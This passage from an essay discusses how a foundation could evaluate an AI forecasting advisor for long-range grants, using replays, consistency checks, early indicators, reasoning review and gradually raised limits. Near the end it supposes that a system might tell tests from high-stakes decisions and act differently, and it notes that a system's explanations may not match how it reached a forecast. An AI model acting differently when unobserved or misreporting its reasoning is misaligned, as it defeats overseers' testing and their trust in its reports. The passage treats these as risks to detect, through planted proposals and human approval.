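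Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 of the events. Access to the news improved the scores of all 12, but every model did worse than the market. The best had a Brier score of 0.546, compared with the market's 0.498. (These scores include questions with several possible answers, so they are not comparable with earlier ones.) The selection of events may even have favoured the models, because Ye and colleagues removed events where the market had been nearly certain of the correct outcome. They did not describe removing events where it had been nearly certain and wrong.

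A replay of this kind becomes less reliable for newer models. All 230 events opened and closed between March and May 2026, so a model trained on later text may know the answers. The short period also limited forecasts to at most three months ahead. To replay five-year questions from 2021, the foundation would need a strong model with no later text in its training data, but the existing historical models are weak.

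### Consistency checks

An evaluator can find some mistakes before the outcomes are known. Suppose the system gives a vaccine a 40% chance of passing its trials by 2031 and, if it passes, a 50% chance of wide use by then. The chance of both must be 20%. If the system gives 35% when asked directly for the chance of both, at least one of its three answers is wrong.

Inconsistent answers set a minimum on a system's errors. If the system gives a project a 60% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure, the two answers add up to 110%. Whatever the true chance, the average squared error of the two answers is at least 0.05², or 0.0025. If they added up to 120%, it would be at least 0.01, as large as the edge the foundation is looking for.

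*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting on a forecaster's contradictory answers. It compared this measure with Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites and questions written from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

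| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chances of yes and no add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same answer when the question is reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities looks promising, but it was the best of the ten checks on the first set of questions, and Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited selection of forecasters. Stronger models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the correlations for the ten checks combined.

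Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's answers to remove a particular type of contradiction. The model then did better on the check for that type, but did not reliably improve on other checks or at predicting real outcomes. A forecaster who always says 50% would pass several of the checks without knowing anything, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) also warns that such tests can be gamed.

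Developers are now working on consistency directly. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) presents a method meant to make related forecasts consistent without making them less accurate. If such methods become common, most systems will pass consistency checks, and passing will be even weaker evidence of accuracy. The foundation can still reject a system for serious contradictions. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which should eventually show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

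### Early indicators

The foundation may be able to score forecasts about a five-year project after one year, using early results instead of waiting for the final outcome. Suppose half of its projects meet their first-year target for recruiting patients, and 60% of those eventually succeed, compared with 20% of the rest. The foundation can then score each original forecast against 60% if the project met its target and 20% if it didn't.

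If these rates are right, using the one-year figures instead of final outcomes reduces noise as well as waiting time. Final outcomes have a standard deviation of about 0.49 around the overall success rate of 40%, while the one-year figures have a standard deviation of 0.20, so comparing two forecasters takes about a sixth as many independent questions.

But the rates must come from finished projects, and new projects may behave differently. Project staff who know the foundation watches recruitment may also recruit quickly at the expense of something else.

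Scoring forecasts against early indicators can also penalise foresight. Suppose a rival drug will probably reach the market in year three, and the system accounts for this and correctly gives a project a 30% chance of success. The project meets its recruitment target, so the foundation scores the forecast against 60%. The system gets a penalty of 0.09, while an advisor who ignored the rival and said 60% gets none. This method gives no credit for foreseeing anything that the first year doesn't reveal, even though the foundation hired the advisor to look five years ahead.

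### Inspecting the reasoning

People often trust things that have no long record. They drive across a new bridge, for example, because engineers understand the materials and can check the calculations. *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, 2022) similarly argues for building AI systems from reasoning steps that people can understand and check, instead of training and judging them only by their final results. This approach is most attractive for long-range questions, where results arrive too late to help.

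The reasoning behind a forecast also helps a client act on it. De Neufville points out in his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), that a probability alone is hard to use because decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

Alexander's example shows how much of a forecast's reasoning a reader can check. He asked FutureSearch's system whether a new project would halve the rate of respiratory infections in the US by 2040. It gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project seemed to have too little money and time, people might not bother with nasal sprays, and nobody routinely measures how many colds Americans catch. A virologist could check the number of viruses in minutes and might notice if the system had overlooked a promising treatment.

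Checking how these reasons lead to 7% is harder. If a project must overcome four obstacles, its overall chance of success is about 6% with a 50% chance at each, under 3% with 40%, and 13% with 60%. A reader could find all three versions equally convincing. If the true chance were 20%, a forecast of 7% would have a squared error of about 0.017, more than the edge the foundation is looking for.

Alexander also asked Preseen's system, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement makes a careless mistake less likely, but all three may have relied on the same published evidence, with the same gaps.

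The system's written explanation may also differ from how it actually produced the forecast. The foundation can test this by changing a fact the explanation relies on. If the system attributes a low forecast to a small budget, the forecast should rise when the same proposal has ten times the budget.

The main objection to relying on such inspection is that the inspectors need a record too. A reviewer may prefer arguments that are confident, detailed or close to her own views, whether or not they are accurate. The bridge engineer's checks are trustworthy because engineers have tested the theory behind them on many earlier bridges, but nobody has tested a theory of five-year health grants as thoroughly.

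The foundation can partly test its reviewers on short-range questions. Reviewers approve or reject the system's reasoning before the outcomes are known, and the foundation later compares the scores of the approved and rejected forecasts. Because the two groups contain different questions, less of the luck cancels out than if the questions were the same. If scores vary by 0.2 from question to question and reviewers approve half of the forecasts, it takes about 6,400 independent questions to detect that the approved ones score 0.01 better. Reviewers who only had to catch gross errors would need a much shorter test. Either test would cover only short-range reasoning, so the foundation would have to assume that the result also holds over five years.

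Reasoning deserves the most weight when reviewers can check each step against established knowledge, such as the usual failure rate of drug trials. Otherwise, a good explanation is better treated as one piece of evidence about skill. Suppose the foundation starts with a 20% belief that the system is better than the panel, and a better system is twice as likely to produce sound reasoning. Seeing sound reasoning raises the belief to 33%. Two more independent checks of the same strength would raise it to 67%. If fluent writing helps a system pass all three checks, they are not independent, and together they would count for little more than one.

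### Raising the stakes in steps

The foundation can average the system's forecasts with the panel's instead of ignoring the system or replacing the panel. MacKay notes that the average of several forecasts scores better than the forecasters' average score. For two advisors who typically differ by 10 percentage points, an equally weighted average scores 0.0025 better than the midpoint of their separate scores. Averaging therefore improves on the panel alone unless the system scores more than 0.005 worse than the panel.

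The table gives the gain or loss per proposal compared with using the panel alone, at $10,000 for each 0.01 of Brier score. It leaves out the cost of replacing the panel.

| Weight on the system | System is 0.02 worse | Equally good | System is 0.01 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$1,100 | +$900 | +$1,900 |
| 50% | −$7,500 | +$2,500 | +$7,500 |
| 100% | −$20,000 | $0 | +$10,000 |

Giving the system a weight of 10% risks little, so a year or two of short-range results, a replay and the consistency checks might be enough to justify it. The first five-year round would measure the gap between the system and the panel to within about 0.03. The foundation could move to equal weights if the system was not clearly behind. Replacing the panel would need much stronger evidence. After the extra cost of $10,000 per proposal, replacement beats an equal average only if the system's true lead is more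 than 0.025.

These figures cover only ordinary errors of judgment, and a system that behaves well on small grants may not behave well on large ones. Applicants have little reason to study how the system evaluates a $20,000 proposal, but for $2 million they may hire someone to write what it rewards. A system that can distinguish tests from important decisions might also act differently when more is at stake. Thousands of good small decisions could not reveal either problem, just as a fund's steady returns can hide the risk of a rare loss.

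The foundation can look for such failures by planting large, realistic proposals with serious hidden flaws among the real ones. If it plants 300 and the system catches the flaws in all of them, the foundation can be 95% confident that the system's failure rate on proposals like these is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted proposals, again with no misses. The result applies to real decisions only if the system cannot recognise the planted proposals and real applicants hide flaws in similar ways.

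Until it has such evidence, the foundation can limit the damage by raising the advisor's grant limit gradually and keeping human approval for grants it could not afford to lose. It should return to the smaller limit after a major upgrade, because the new model has not yet handled a large grant.
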